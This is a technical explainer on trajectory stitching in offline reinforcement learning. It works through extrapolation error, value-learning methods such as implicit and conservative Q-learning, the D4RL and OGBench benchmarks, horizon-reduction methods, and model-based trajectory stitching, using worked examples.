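# Trajectory stitching in offline reinforcement learning

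## Offline reinforcement learning and what stitching means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to make a sequence of decisions. In the usual, online form, the program tries actions, observes the results and adjusts. In offline reinforcement learning, it must learn to act as well as possible from a fixed log of past behaviour alone. The log may come from people, hand-written controllers or earlier learned programs. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of medicine, where clinicians would not let a half-trained program treat patients but treatment histories already exist.

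The same tutorial describes a cooking robot whose logs include a soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers. The robot could probably learn from these logs to make a soup with onions and carrots, though it has never made one. More generally, trajectory stitching means combining parts of different logged trajectories into a course of action that no single one contains.

### States, actions and values

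A state s describes the situation at one moment, such as the joint angles and speeds of a walking robot. In each state, the agent (the program that makes the decisions) takes an action a, and the environment returns a reward r, which is a single number, and a next state s′. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each possible action. The behaviour policy is the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the log.

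The discounted return measures how well a policy does. It is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the second step adds 9 to the return. The value V(s) is the expected return when the agent starts from state s and follows the policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in s and follows the policy afterwards. Q(s, a) therefore equals the immediate reward plus γ times V(s′), averaged over the possible next states s′.

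Q-learning turns that relation into a training rule. It goes through the recorded transitions, each made up of s, a, r and s′, and moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over all actions a′ possible in s′. This step is a Bellman update. The target itself contains a learned estimate, a practice that researchers call bootstrapping, and methods that learn values this way go under the name of temporal-difference (TD) learning. The finished policy simply takes the action with the highest Q in each state. When actions are continuous, like the torques on a robot's joints, nobody can list them all, so a second network (the actor) learns to output whatever action the Q-network (the critic) rates highest. The maximum is still there, only hidden in the actor's training.

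In a small problem the Q-values fit in a table, and Q-learning converges to the optimal values as long as the data keep covering every transition. Larger problems need a neural network instead, which outputs a value for any state and action, including combinations nobody has tried.

### Why Q-learning fails on a fixed log

That last property breaks Q-learning offline. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) explains that each update changes Q only at a state and action that occur in the log, while the target uses Q at whichever action the current policy prefers in s′. If that action never occurs in s′ in the log, no update has trained the Q-value used in the target.

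Suppose the log contains only one action in s′, with a value of 5, and the network outputs 30 for an untried action whose true value is 0. With a discount of 0.9 and no immediate reward, the target for the step into s′ becomes 27 instead of 4.5, and the target for the step before that becomes 24.3. Each round of updates spreads the error further back, even to states that are well documented in the log. The network may well overestimate some untried actions and underestimate others, but taking the maximum selects the overestimates.

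Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the problem extrapolation error and traced it to several sources. The simplest is missing data. The estimate for an untried action can be arbitrarily bad if the log contains nothing similar. In a stochastic environment, the log also holds only a finite sample of each action's possible outcomes, which biases the targets. Finally, training weights each state-action pair by how often it occurs in the log, so the fit is worst for pairs the old policy rarely visited, even if the new policy would choose them often.

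The experiments used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm. In one run, a DDPG agent trained for a million steps with heavy random noise on its actions, and a fresh agent trained only on the stored data did worse. In another, a trained expert produced the million transitions, and the agent trained on them soon drifted to non-expert actions and its value estimates diverged. The cleanest comparison trained two agents side by side with the same algorithm on the same transitions, but only one of them chose the actions. The passive agent did worse in every trial. Since the data and the algorithm were identical, the remaining difference was that the active agent could try actions it overrated, get poor results and correct their values.

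Continuous actions, which no log can cover exhaustively, can only partly explain poor performance in offline reinforcement learning. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested existing algorithms on Atari video games, where the actions are a short list of joystick moves, using logs from a single behaviour policy. The algorithms still did worse than the behaviour policy, and the strongest performers were those with stable value estimates.

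### Unfamiliar actions, unfamiliar states, changed environments

The failure above comes from unfamiliar actions and occurs during training. Levine and colleagues call it one of the largest obstacles to using these methods offline.

Unfamiliar states cause problems when the policy runs. Levine and colleagues point out that ordinary Q-learning on a log evaluates the network only at states in the log, so a shift in states doesn't affect training. (Methods that also train on imagined states lose this protection.) When the policy runs, however, it makes a small mistake and reaches a state the log does not cover, where it has not learned how to act. They illustrate how these mistakes can accumulate with a known result on imitation. If a policy copies correct actions and errs with probability ε on states like those in its training data, the best available guarantee on its number of mistakes over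 H steps grows as H²ε. If the policy could collect the states it actually visits and learn the right action for each, the guarantee would grow as Hε. For 100 steps and an error rate of one per cent, the guarantees are 100 mistakes and 1, leaving aside a constant. The first is uninformative because a policy cannot make more than 100 mistakes in 100 steps.

A policy can also fail because the environment differs from the one in which the data was logged. If the log comes from a robot with a sound leg and the policy runs on one with a weak motor, the logged transitions are wrong for the second robot, and the policy can fail even if it never strays from the logged states and actions. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) treats robustness to changed rewards or dynamics as a separate kind of generalisation from the kind stitching requires.

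### Two trajectories, three cases

A dataset contains two logged trajectories, and the discount is 0.9. Log 1 runs from state s0 to m to x and earns 0. Log 2 runs from t0 to m′ to g and earns 10 on reaching g. An agent starts in s0, and how much a better policy could earn from there depends on how m relates to m′.

**Case A: m and m′ are the same state.** The agent can enter m as in Log 1 and leave it as in Log 2. The reward comes on the second step, so the value of s0 is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Q-learning needs two updates to find this value. The first uses the transition from m to g and sets the value of that action to 10. The second uses the transition from s0 to m and multiplies the larger of m's two action values, 0 and 10, by 0.9. Extrapolation error does not arise as long as the maximum covers only these two logged actions.

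Behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to copy the logged actions, gets half as much. If both exits from m are equally common in the log, the cloned policy takes each half the time, so m is worth 5 and s0 is worth 4.5. Hepburn and Montana (2022), in *Model-based trajectory stitching for improved behavioural cloning and its applications*, say this happens because cloning cannot identify which state-action pairs are important.

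The cloned policy earns some reward even though no logged trajectory went from s0 to g, and Ghugare and colleagues build their account of stitching on this slightly odd result. A policy cloned from a mixture of policies visits each state as often, overall, as the mixture did, yet it can connect pairs of states that none of the contributing policies connected. In Case A, a million more trajectories from the same two policies would still include none from s0 to g. A method that learns which action to take to reach a goal from pairs found within single trajectories is therefore never trained on the pair it needs. Ghugare and colleagues call the ability to handle such pairs combinatorial generalisation. They measure it as the gap in success between the state-goal pairs that the cloned policy produces and the pairs that occur within the logged trajectories.

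In **case B**, m′ differs from m, but one unlogged action leads from s0 straight to m′. The best path is s0, m′, g, and s0 is again worth 9. A table of Q-values filled from the log gives s0 a value of 0, because no logged transition links s0 to m′. A method has to find the missing action, and that action has to work in the real environment. Hepburn and Montana use "stitching" to mean finding such an action. At each logged step, their method looks for a different action that would have led to a better state from another trajectory. It adds new actions but uses only states from the log.

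**Case C: m′ lies three steps from m, through unlogged states.** The route is s0, m, two unlogged states, m′ and g. The reward comes on the last of the five steps, so s0 is worth 10 × 0.9⁴ = 6.56. The detour lowers the value by more than a quarter, and finding it requires some knowledge of states that have no data.

Methods differ in which of these cases they can attempt. Implicit Q-learning, which learns values without evaluating actions outside the dataset, suits Case A. MOPO trains a policy on rollouts from a learned dynamics model, and Diffuser generates a whole trajectory at once. Both can, at least in principle, pass through states that are not in the dataset, as Case C requires.

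Case A hardly ever occurs in practice, according to Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*. They compare an ant crawling on a sheet of paper, whose path crosses itself often, with a fly in an empty room, whose path crosses itself far less. The path of a robot with dozens of joint angles and speeds crosses itself even less often than the fly's. They call Case A exact stitching, because the trajectories share a waypoint. Cases B and C both count as generalised stitching, where the waypoints do not match. They also distinguish closed settings, in which the joined route can stay among logged states, from open ones, in which efficient routes tend to leave them. Case B is closed and Case C is open.

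The border between A and B is less clear than the example suggests. A neural network tends to give similar values to similar states, so it treats two trajectories that pass close to each other much as if they had met. This is often harmless, but Hepburn and Montana point out that two states can be close in straight-line distance while a wall between them makes one unreachable from the other. In that case, the network joins trajectories that the agent cannot move between.

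Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) introduced the word "stitching" to offline reinforcement learning in their benchmark paper, *D4RL*. In their example, one logged trajectory goes from A to B and another from B to C, and an agent can combine them into a trajectory from A to C. They contrasted this with "relying on generalization outside of the dataset". Read strictly, that wording includes Case A, excludes Case C and leaves Case B arguable. But they soon use the term more loosely, since they expect methods to need generalisation to unseen states in the paper's kitchen tasks, where a robot arm has to do things such as open a microwave and move a kettle. The idea is older than the word, and Ghugare and colleagues credit the property to a 2008 paper by Brian Ziebart and others on inferring rewards from observed behaviour.

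They also found that the literature uses "stitching" for several abilities. Sometimes it means preferring a rare good path to a common bad one, which mostly requires learning efficiently from few examples. Sometimes it means evaluating and repeatedly improving a policy other than the one that produced the data. They study the ability to connect states that never occur in the same trajectory, which is closest to the definition used here.

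### D4RL and OGBench

D4RL supplies fixed logs, typically of a million steps, and simulators in which researchers run the finished policy. Its scores are normalised:

100 × (score − random score) / (expert score − random score).

The normalised score is 0 for a random policy and 100 for an expert. On one Hopper log, for instance, behavioural cloning got a raw return of 923.5. A random policy gets about −20 and the expert 3,234.3, so the normalised score is 29.0.

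The locomotion tasks use three simulated robots, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Each robot has four logs. The "random" log comes from an untrained policy, the "medium" log comes from a policy whose training stopped early, the "medium-replay" log contains everything that policy experienced while it was learning, and the "medium-expert" log mixes medium and expert data in equal parts. Fu and colleagues chose these logs for their suboptimal data and narrow coverage, and did not present them as tests of stitching. A method can score well on a mixed log by copying the better trajectories, without joining parts of different ones.

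AntMaze was designed to test stitching. A four-legged robot with eight joints has to reach a goal in a maze and receives a reward of 1 only on arrival, so the normalised score is effectively a success rate. There are three maze sizes. In some logs the robot travels between random places ("diverse") and in others between hand-picked ones ("play"), and most of the logged behaviour is unrelated to the goal at test time. In the first results on the medium mazes, behavioural cloning scored 0. Conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions outside the log, scored 61.2 on "play" and 53.7 on "diverse", and no other method scored above 8. On the large mazes, conservative Q-learning scored 15.8 on "play" and 14.9 on "diverse".

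It is doubtful that AntMaze requires stitching. Ghugare and colleagues examined the D4RL maze data and found that most of the start-goal pairs used for testing already occurred in the training distribution. A method could therefore succeed by imitating trajectories that run all the way from start to goal, which would explain why some pure imitation methods do well there. A high AntMaze score is weak evidence of stitching unless something else rules out imitation. *GoldenStart* (2026), a paper on distilling generative policies, still describes AntMaze as a test of stitching. Separately, *D5RL* (2024), a proposed replacement benchmark built on models of real robots, notes that scores on the most widely used datasets are saturating, which leaves little room for improvement.

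*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) tries to rule it out by construction. It provides 85 datasets across eight types of environment, including mazes, robot-arm tasks and a drawing game. The logs contain no rewards. At test time the agent is given a goal state to reach, and its score is the success rate over five fixed start-goal pairs per task. Park and colleagues describe a "goal stitching" that helps even when every logged trajectory is optimal, whereas ordinary stitching helps only when the logged behaviour is suboptimal. If Log 1 were an expert run to x and Log 2 an expert run to g, an agent starting in s0 with goal g would still have to combine them.

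In the mazes, the same robot comes with different logs. The "navigate" log comes from a noisy expert that moves from one random goal to the next. The "stitch" log contains only trajectories of at most four maze cells, so an agent must join as many as eight of them to finish a task. The "explore" log records near-random motion with wide coverage. Other environments require stitching in different ways. In AntSoccer, where the four-legged robot has to dribble a ball, the stitch log contains runs without the ball and runs that start with the ball close by, but never the complete task.

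The table gives the four-legged robot's success rates, in per cent, for three of the six reference methods. Goal-conditioned cloning copies the action that led towards a goal. Contrastive reinforcement learning estimates values from what happened later in each logged trajectory, without bootstrapping. Hierarchical implicit Q-learning learns values by bootstrapping and uses them to derive a two-level policy in which one level sets subgoals for the other.

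| Maze | Log | Goal-conditioned cloning | Contrastive RL | Hierarchical implicit Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | navigate | 29 | 95 | 96 |
| Medium | stitch | 45 | 53 | 94 |
| Large | navigate | 24 | 83 | 91 |
| Large | stitch | 3 | 11 | 67 |
| Giant | navigate | 0 | 16 | 65 |
| Giant | stitch | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In the large maze, contrastive learning was close to the hierarchical method on the navigate log but far behind it on the stitch log. A benchmark with only long trajectories would have hidden this difference. Cloning did better on the stitch log in the medium maze, so short trajectories are not harder for every method at every size. In the giant maze, none of the six methods exceeded 2 per cent when trained on the stitch log. The maze alone does not explain these low scores, since the hierarchical method reached 65 per cent there when the log contained long runs.

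## The view that value learning on the log is enough

Every transition in the log happened, whereas a learned dynamics model can predict transitions that never would. Where two trajectories pass through the same state, the value of that state reflects what followed in both, so value learning can join them without predicting any transitions. Total reward cannot join trajectories this way. *QHyer* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a state that lies on one successful trajectory and one failed one, and so has two contradictory returns but only one value.

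### Carrying the reward back to s0

In Case A, where m and m′ are the same state, the log contains four transitions. In the table below, every Q-value starts at 0, and each sweep updates the Q-values once for each of the four transitions, with a discount of 0.9.

| Transition | Start | After sweep 1 | After sweep 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| m to g (reward 10) | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| m to x | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s0 to m | 0 | 0 | 9 |
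| t0 to m | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The value of 9 for the step from s0 to m is 0.9 × max(10, 0), and further sweeps change nothing. The reward moves back one transition per sweep, so a reward a thousand steps away takes a thousand sweeps to reach the start.

The stitching here comes from taking the maximum over the values of the next actions. SARSA, a more cautious alternative, updates towards the value of whichever action came next in the log. It never uses the value of an unlogged action, but it averages the values of the two exits from m and gives s0 a value of only 4.5. The difficulty is to keep the maximum without including the overestimated values of untried actions.

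### Implicit Q-learning

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, approximate the maximum with a lopsided average. Their method trains a state-value network V alongside the Q-network. The loss for V, averaged over logged pairs of s and a, is

L(u) = |τ − 1(u < 0)| · u², with u = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where 1(u < 0) equals 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.5 this is an ordinary squared error and V settles at the mean of the logged actions' values. With τ = 0.9, an action worth more than V(s) pulls nine times as hard as an equally distant action worth less, so V(s) moves up towards the best logged action. Statisticians call the resulting number the τ-expectile.

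In Case A, if the two exits from m, worth 0 and 10, are equally common, V(m) settles where τ(10 − V) = (1 − τ)V, so V(m) = 10τ. This is 5 at τ = 0.5 and 9 at τ = 0.9, which makes the estimated value of s0 4.5 and 8.1, against a true optimum of 9. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that as τ approaches 1, V approaches the maximum over all actions that the behaviour policy might take. They also note that the optimisation gets harder as τ increases, and they treat τ as a setting to tune. When the good exit is rare, V(m) can be far below the maximum even at high τ. If only one visit to m in a hundred leads to g, V(m) is about 0.8 at τ = 0.9 and only 5 at τ = 0.99.

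The Q-network has an ordinary squared loss over logged transitions:

(r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))².

Using separate networks for Q and V keeps lucky outcomes from inflating the value estimates. The Q-loss averages over chance outcomes, so the V-loss favours high values only across actions. Dropping V and applying the asymmetric loss directly to the Q-targets would be simpler, but it would overestimate actions whose outcomes depend on chance. For example, if an action gives a reward of 10 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, its true value is 1, but the 0.9-expectile of its outcomes is 5.

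Once the values have settled, a third step extracts a policy by advantage-weighted imitation. The policy network copies logged actions, but each one counts with weight

exp(β · (Q(s, a) − V(s))).

With β = 0, this is behavioural cloning. In Case A with τ = 0.9 and β = 3, the exit to g gets a weight of e³, about 20, and the exit to x gets e⁻²⁷, which is practically zero. The policy therefore goes from m to g.

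None of these three losses uses an unlogged action. The V-loss uses Q only at state-action pairs in the log. The Q-loss needs the value of the next state, but V takes no action as input, so the loss doesn't require a next action. The policy is trained to copy logged actions and does not affect the value estimates. The Q-network may well still assign 30 to an untried action whose true value is 0, but no training target uses that estimate. This protection covers only training, because the finished policy is also a network and can output an action that lies between logged ones.

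Conservative Q-learning, introduced by Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, evaluates unlogged actions in order to lower their values. It adds to the usual Bellman error a constant α times the gap between the average Q of actions that the current policy favours and the average Q of logged actions. Training shrinks that gap, which lowers the values of untried actions that look too good and raises those of logged actions. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with α large enough, the estimated value of the policy does not exceed its true value. The proof assumes for simplicity that every action has some probability in the log at every logged state, which is not true of real logs of continuous actions. The penalty also does not distinguish good untried actions from bad ones.

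### What the AntMaze scores show

Kostrikov and colleagues compared several methods on version 0 of the D4RL AntMaze logs. These included one-step reinforcement learning, which learns the value of the behaviour policy and improves on that policy only once.

| AntMaze log (v0) | Behavioural cloning | One-step RL | Conservative Q-learning | Implicit Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 54.6 | 64.3 | 74.0 | 87.5 |
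| U-shaped, diverse | 45.6 | 60.7 | 84.0 | 62.2 |
| Medium, play | 0.0 | 0.3 | 61.2 | 71.2 |
| Medium, diverse | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53.7 | 70.0 |
| Large, play | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 | 39.6 |
| Large, diverse | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.9 | 47.5 |
| Total | 100.2 | 125.3 | 303.6 | 378.0 |

The difference between the last two columns is less certain than the difference between those two and the rest. The conservative Q-learning figures match those in its original paper, but when Kostrikov and colleagues ran the method as the starting point for a later experiment, it totaled 151.5 on the same six logs. On the nine locomotion logs, the differences between methods are small. Implicit Q-learning totals 692.4, conservative Q-learning 698.5 and one-step learning 684.6, while cloning only the best tenth of the trajectories gives 666.2.

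Repeated Bellman updates matter a great deal in the mazes, but this does not prove that they were stitching. In a small demonstration, Kostrikov and colleagues logged one optimal trajectory and 99 random ones in a U-shaped maze. The log contained the whole route, so nothing had to be joined, but one-step learning still failed because its values averaged over the random movement and faded to almost nothing far from the goal. If half the exits lead nowhere at each of ten successive junctions, the plain average passes back about 0.1 per cent of the reward, before discounting, and the 0.9-expectile about 35 per cent. One-step learning could fail in AntMaze for the same reason, and Park and colleagues list D4RL's AntMaze among the tasks that do not require goal stitching. Their large maze with short logged trajectories, where the hierarchical form of implicit Q-learning far outscored contrastive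 learning, is better evidence that value learning on the log is enough.

### When it beats cloning

Value learning is more trouble than cloning, and on good demonstrations it may gain nothing. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, worked out when it pays. They assume that no trajectory can earn more than 1, as in tasks that simply succeed or fail. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall from the best possible return is at most

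- cloning: (C* − 1)H/2 + |S|H/N
- conservative value learning: √(C*|S|H/N) + C*|S|H/N

Here |S| is the number of states, N is the number of logged transitions and H = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon. C* measures how well the log covers the optimal policy. It is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the optimal policy visits a pair to how often that pair occurs in the log. Data from the optimal policy has C* = 1.

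The first cloning term does not depend on N, so more data of the same kind does not reduce it. With γ = 0.99 and C* = 1.01, a log very close to optimal, that term is 0.5 out of a possible 1. Both terms for value learning shrink as the log grows. When C* is exactly 1, however, the first cloning term vanishes, and Kumar and colleagues show that no offline method can guarantee a shortfall below |S|H/N in every environment. Cloning already achieves that bound up to logarithmic factors, so with optimal demonstrations and no further assumptions, value learning cannot improve on cloning's guarantee by more than those factors.

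They find four conditions that tip the balance.

- **Changed starting states.** If the policy starts from different places than the expert did, C* rises above 1 even though every logged action was right.
- **Few critical states.** In a wide corridor many directions are good enough, and only the narrow doorway demands a particular action. Value learning can use rewards to find any good-enough action, while cloning has to match the expert everywhere. Along a cliff edge, where each wrong step is fatal, the advantage disappears.
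- **Noisy data with good coverage.** If the log visits every state-action pair that the optimal policy visits often, the shortfall of value learning can grow as √H, against H for cloning on the same amount of expert data. Mistakes in the log show what happens off the path and how to get back.
- **Long tasks with poor trajectories to recombine.** A failed run through a maze may contain a stretch of the right route. One improvement over the behaviour policy is often too little to exploit it, and the benefit of repeated improvement grows with the horizon.

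Experiments mostly support this. In one simulated task, a robot clears an object out of the way, opens a drawer and grasps what is inside. Cloning expert data succeeded 14.5 per cent of the time, while conservative Q-learning with an equal amount of noisy expert data succeeded 85.7 per cent of the time. On pure expert data, the results depended heavily on tuning. In the medium AntMaze, cloning scored 53.2, while conservative Q-learning scored 20.8 with default settings and 55.9 after tuning that used only the log. With human demonstrations of opening a door, cloning stayed ahead at 86.3 against 79.1. The theory covers values stored in tables, and Kumar and colleagues leave neural networks to later work.

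### Cases B and C

With a table of values, implicit Q-learning approaches the best value available through logged actions. Kumar and colleagues show in their 2020 paper that, in the same setting, conservative Q-learning maximises return minus a penalty for departing from the behaviour policy, in an imaginary environment made up only of the logged transitions. In Cases B and C that environment has no path from s0 to g, so s0 is worth 0 however long training runs.

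This distinction is less clear with neural networks. Suppose that in Case B the states m and m′ are so similar that the V-network gives both a value of 5, halfway between 0 and 10. The step from s0 to m is then worth 4.5, and the policy chooses that step. During policy extraction, the action from m′ to g has an advantage of +5 and the action from m to x has −5, so the policy learns to copy the first action in all nearby states, including m. The agent then reaches g unless something like a wall separates m from m′, which training does not check.

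Even in the lucky case, the agent has not found Case B's shortcut, the single unlogged action that leads from s0 directly to m′. Implicit Q-learning gives that action no weight because it copies only logged actions, and conservative Q-learning lowers its estimated value.

Case C is harder still. An agent at m that takes the action from m′ reaches states on which neither the value function nor the policy was trained. Extrapolation might get the agent through the three steps to m′, but no Bellman update connects the two trajectories. More data would help, because a denser log leaves fewer states without a close neighbour. A defender of this view could reasonably attribute the whole problem to small logs.

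### The horizon problem

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested how much these methods improve with more data. They generated up to a billion transitions for each of four very hard OGBench tasks, a thousand times the usual size, and removed other difficulties such as image inputs and goals outside the data. Implicit Q-learning, contrastive reinforcement learning, an actor-critic method with a cloning term and a strong form of cloning all levelled off far below full success on at least some tasks. All four failed completely at rearranging eight cubes. A network 35 times larger did not solve that task, and neither did nine other changes to the training set-up. The logs seem adequate, since the same algorithms solved versions with fewer objects using data from the same scripted policy.

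They blame the horizon, because errors in the Bellman targets accumulate over a long chain of updates. To isolate the effect, they built a "combination lock", a line of H states with two actions each. The correct action moves the agent forward, the wrong one sends it back to the beginning, and every step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the end. They compared ordinary one-step Q-learning with a version that adds up 64 logged rewards before using an estimate. Both have the same correct Q-values to learn, but the second needs a chain of updates only 1/64 as long. As the lock grew from 256 to 4,096 states, one-step learning deteriorated faster than the 64-step version, and its Q-values had larger errors.

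Using n-step returns, which add up several logged rewards before relying on a value estimate, also improved results on the large robot tasks. Park and colleagues' method, SHARSA, shortens the horizon for both the values and the policy, and it generally scaled best to a billion transitions. It mainly combines SARSA and behavioral cloning, so its value updates don't use Q-learning's maximum.

Longer returns can prevent stitching, as in Case A. The only logged trajectory through s0 runs from s0 to m to x. A two-step return from s0 follows it to the end and gives 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × V(x) = 0. The target cannot change trajectories at m, which is inside the two-step window, so it misses the value of 9 that one-step updates found. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that shortening the horizon changes the learning problem and can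 lose information irreversibly.

Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, accept part of this drawback. They use multi-step targets in conservative value learning, which draws the values towards those of the behaviour policy. This reduces excessive pessimism, and their method beat one-step baselines across D4RL.

### Choosing the horizon

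VAST, from Zheng, Zhan and Yan (2026), in *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching*, lets the length of each backup vary. It first trains a function G(s, s⁺, k), the discounted reward collected on the way from s to s⁺ in exactly k steps. Logged segments supply the training targets. A second loss requires that G for a long segment equal G for its first part plus the discounted G for the rest. The value update then becomes

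V(s) = max over k and s_k of [ G(s, s_k, k) + γᵏV(s_k) ],

where s_k is a state reachable in k steps. In Case A the update at s0 can choose m with k = 1, worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, or x with k = 2, worth 0. It takes the first and recovers the stitch. Where no useful junction lies nearby, it can jump much further and save a long chain of updates.

In practice nobody can list every reachable state, so a generative network (a diffusion or flow model) proposes pairs of k and s_k, and the expectile loss from implicit Q-learning replaces the maximum. A separate policy, trained by imitation, generates candidate actions for reaching the proposed state, and the Q-network selects one. Training keeps to the log less strictly than implicit Q-learning does, because it evaluates G and V at proposed states that may not be in the log.

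Zheng and colleagues tested VAST on 50 OGBench tasks with rewards added. On the 30 easier tasks, VAST averaged 64 per cent success, against 59 per cent for the next best method and 30 per cent for implicit Q-learning. On the 20 hard tasks, it averaged 12 per cent, against 7 per cent for the runners-up. It did best at handling objects, with 75 per cent on the two-cube tasks, where one-step implicit Q-learning got 7 per cent. On the four-cube tasks it got 1 per cent, and every other method got 0. In the giant ant maze, a plain five-step return did better than VAST, with 37 per cent against 20 per cent.

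Hierarchical action chunking shortens the chain at two levels. In *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (Jawaid, 2026), a high-level policy picks a subgoal c steps ahead, and a low-level policy issues k actions at once to reach it. The low-level Q-network estimates the value of the whole block of k actions, and its k-step target refers to those same actions. This removes the bias that ordinary n-step returns have when the learned policy would have acted differently along the way.

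Jawaid supposes that each backup adds an error of at most ε. One-step learning over T steps then accumulates up to Tε, and the two-level method accumulates up to

(T/c)ε + (c/k)ε.

For a task of 1,000 steps, the one-step bound is 1,000ε, where ε is the error per backup. A hierarchy with single actions at the low level lowers the bound to about 63ε at the best choice of c, and using blocks of five actions lowers it to about 28ε. Jawaid presents this as intuition, since a neural network's error per backup may exceed any fixed bound.

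Across nine OGBench tasks, the method averaged 53 per cent, against 42 for hierarchical implicit Q-learning and 13 for the flat version. The gains came mainly from mazes. A simulated humanoid in the giant maze succeeded 33 per cent of the time, up from 10, but the two hierarchical methods tied at 68 in the giant ant maze. Jawaid set τ to 0.5 in all the mazes, so the value networks learned the average of what the log contained, not a maximum. Any improvement came from the choice of subgoals and action blocks.

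The hierarchical method did worse than a rival without a hierarchy on tasks that involved handling objects. It scored 1 per cent against the rival's 16 on a 24-button puzzle, and 65 against 76 on a task with several household objects. Jawaid suspects that the difference comes from how many actions each method commits to at a time. The rival's Q-network looks 25 steps ahead while its policy carries out only five actions at a time, whereas the hierarchical method uses the same block length for both.

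## The view that logged states should be joined by single learned steps

In Case B, a single unlogged action leads from s0 straight to m′. Value learning on the log cannot find this action, but a learned model might. Models become unreliable when they run on their own predictions, so this view limits the model to one step at a time. It also requires the step to start and end in logged states, whereas a one-step rollout ends in a state generated by the model. After the new action, the agent is back in a logged state, where the log's rewards and values apply again.

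### Artificial trajectories

Researchers were joining recorded transitions end to end well before deep offline reinforcement learning. In *Batch mode reinforcement learning based on the synthesis of artificial trajectories*, Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues (2012) sought an alternative to the learned function approximators used by most methods for continuous states. To estimate what a policy would earn, their method starts in the initial state and finds the logged transition whose state and action are closest to the current state and the action the policy would take there. It adds the recorded reward to the total, then repeats the search from the state where that transition ended. The result is a chain of real transitions with a small gap at each join.

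If the environment is smooth, the damage from a gap has a limit. Consider a deterministic environment, a fixed sequence of actions and no discount. Suppose that the same action, taken from two states a distance d apart, gives rewards that differ by at most L_r·d and next states at most L_f·d apart. (Mathematicians call these Lipschitz conditions.) A gap of d then changes the current reward by at most L_r·d, the following one by at most L_r·L_f·d, and so on. With N steps to go, the total is at most

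L_r (1 + L_f + … + L_f^(N−1)) · d.

Adding up the logged rewards and subtracting this amount at each join gives a lower bound on the action sequence's return. The amount subtracted can be large. With L_r = 1, ten steps to go and a gap of 0.1, it is 1 if L_f = 1 and 11.3 if L_f = 1.5.

In Case B the chain uses the step from s0 to m and continues with the step from m′ to g, as if m were m′. If the two states are 0.5 apart and L_r = 4, the chain collects 10 and loses 2, which guarantees a return of 8. If a wall beside m means that the same action earns 10 from m′ and nothing from m, L_r must be at least 20 and the guarantee drops to 0, which is correct. The difficulty is that the constants must be known beforehand, since logged data can show that a constant is too small but not that it is large enough.

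The chain also still goes through m. The method tolerates the gap between m and m′ and does not search for the action that would avoid it.

### Trajectory Stitching, step by step

Hepburn and Montana look for that action. They start from two ways of writing the probability of a trajectory. The usual one multiplies, at every step, the probability of the action and the probability of where it leads:

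p(a | s) · p(s′ | s, a).

The same quantity also equals

p(s′ | s) · p(a | s, s′),

which first gives the next state and then the action that led there. The second form suggests a way to repair a poor trajectory, namely to swap a next state for a better one and then work out the action. Their method, Trajectory Stitching, does this as follows.

1. **Train the models.** Seven networks, of which the method uses the best five, each predict the next state from the current state as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. An inverse dynamics model learns which action connects a state to its successor. It is a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that turns random noise and some given information into a plausible sample. Another network predicts rewards, and a value network V learns how well the behaviour policy does from each state.
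2. **Search for a better successor.** At each logged step from s to s′, look through the log for a state ŝ′ with a higher value than s′. To save computation, the search covers only logged states close to s′ and logged successors of states close to s.
3. **Check that the successor is plausible.** The lowest probability that any of the five networks gives to ŝ′ must exceed the highest that any of them gives to s′. Among the candidates that pass, take the most valuable.
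4. **Generate the action.** The autoencoder produces an action from s and ŝ′, the reward network predicts its reward, and the walk continues from ŝ′ along that state's own trajectory, where further swaps can follow.
5. **Compare whole trajectories.** The new trajectory replaces the old one only if its predicted total reward is more than 1.1 times the old total.
6. **Repeat.** Retrain V on the new log and go through all the trajectories again, five times in total. Then clone the result.

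The third step is deliberately strict because, according to Hepburn and Montana, predictions for recorded pairs of states deserve more trust than predictions for new pairs. If the five networks rate ŝ′ at 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3 and s′ at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, the swap goes ahead, because the lowest rating of ŝ′ (0.8) exceeds the highest rating of s′ (0.7). If one network had rated s′ at 0.9, the swap would not go ahead.

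The margin in step 5 protects against errors in the predicted rewards, but it assumes that totals are positive. If the old total is −100, the threshold is −110, and a worse trajectory worth −109 would pass. Step 2 compares the values of the two next states but ignores the rewards for entering them. In Case A the reward comes on entering g, where the task ends, so g and x both have a value of 0 and the method does not switch from one to the other.

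### Trajectory Stitching on Case B

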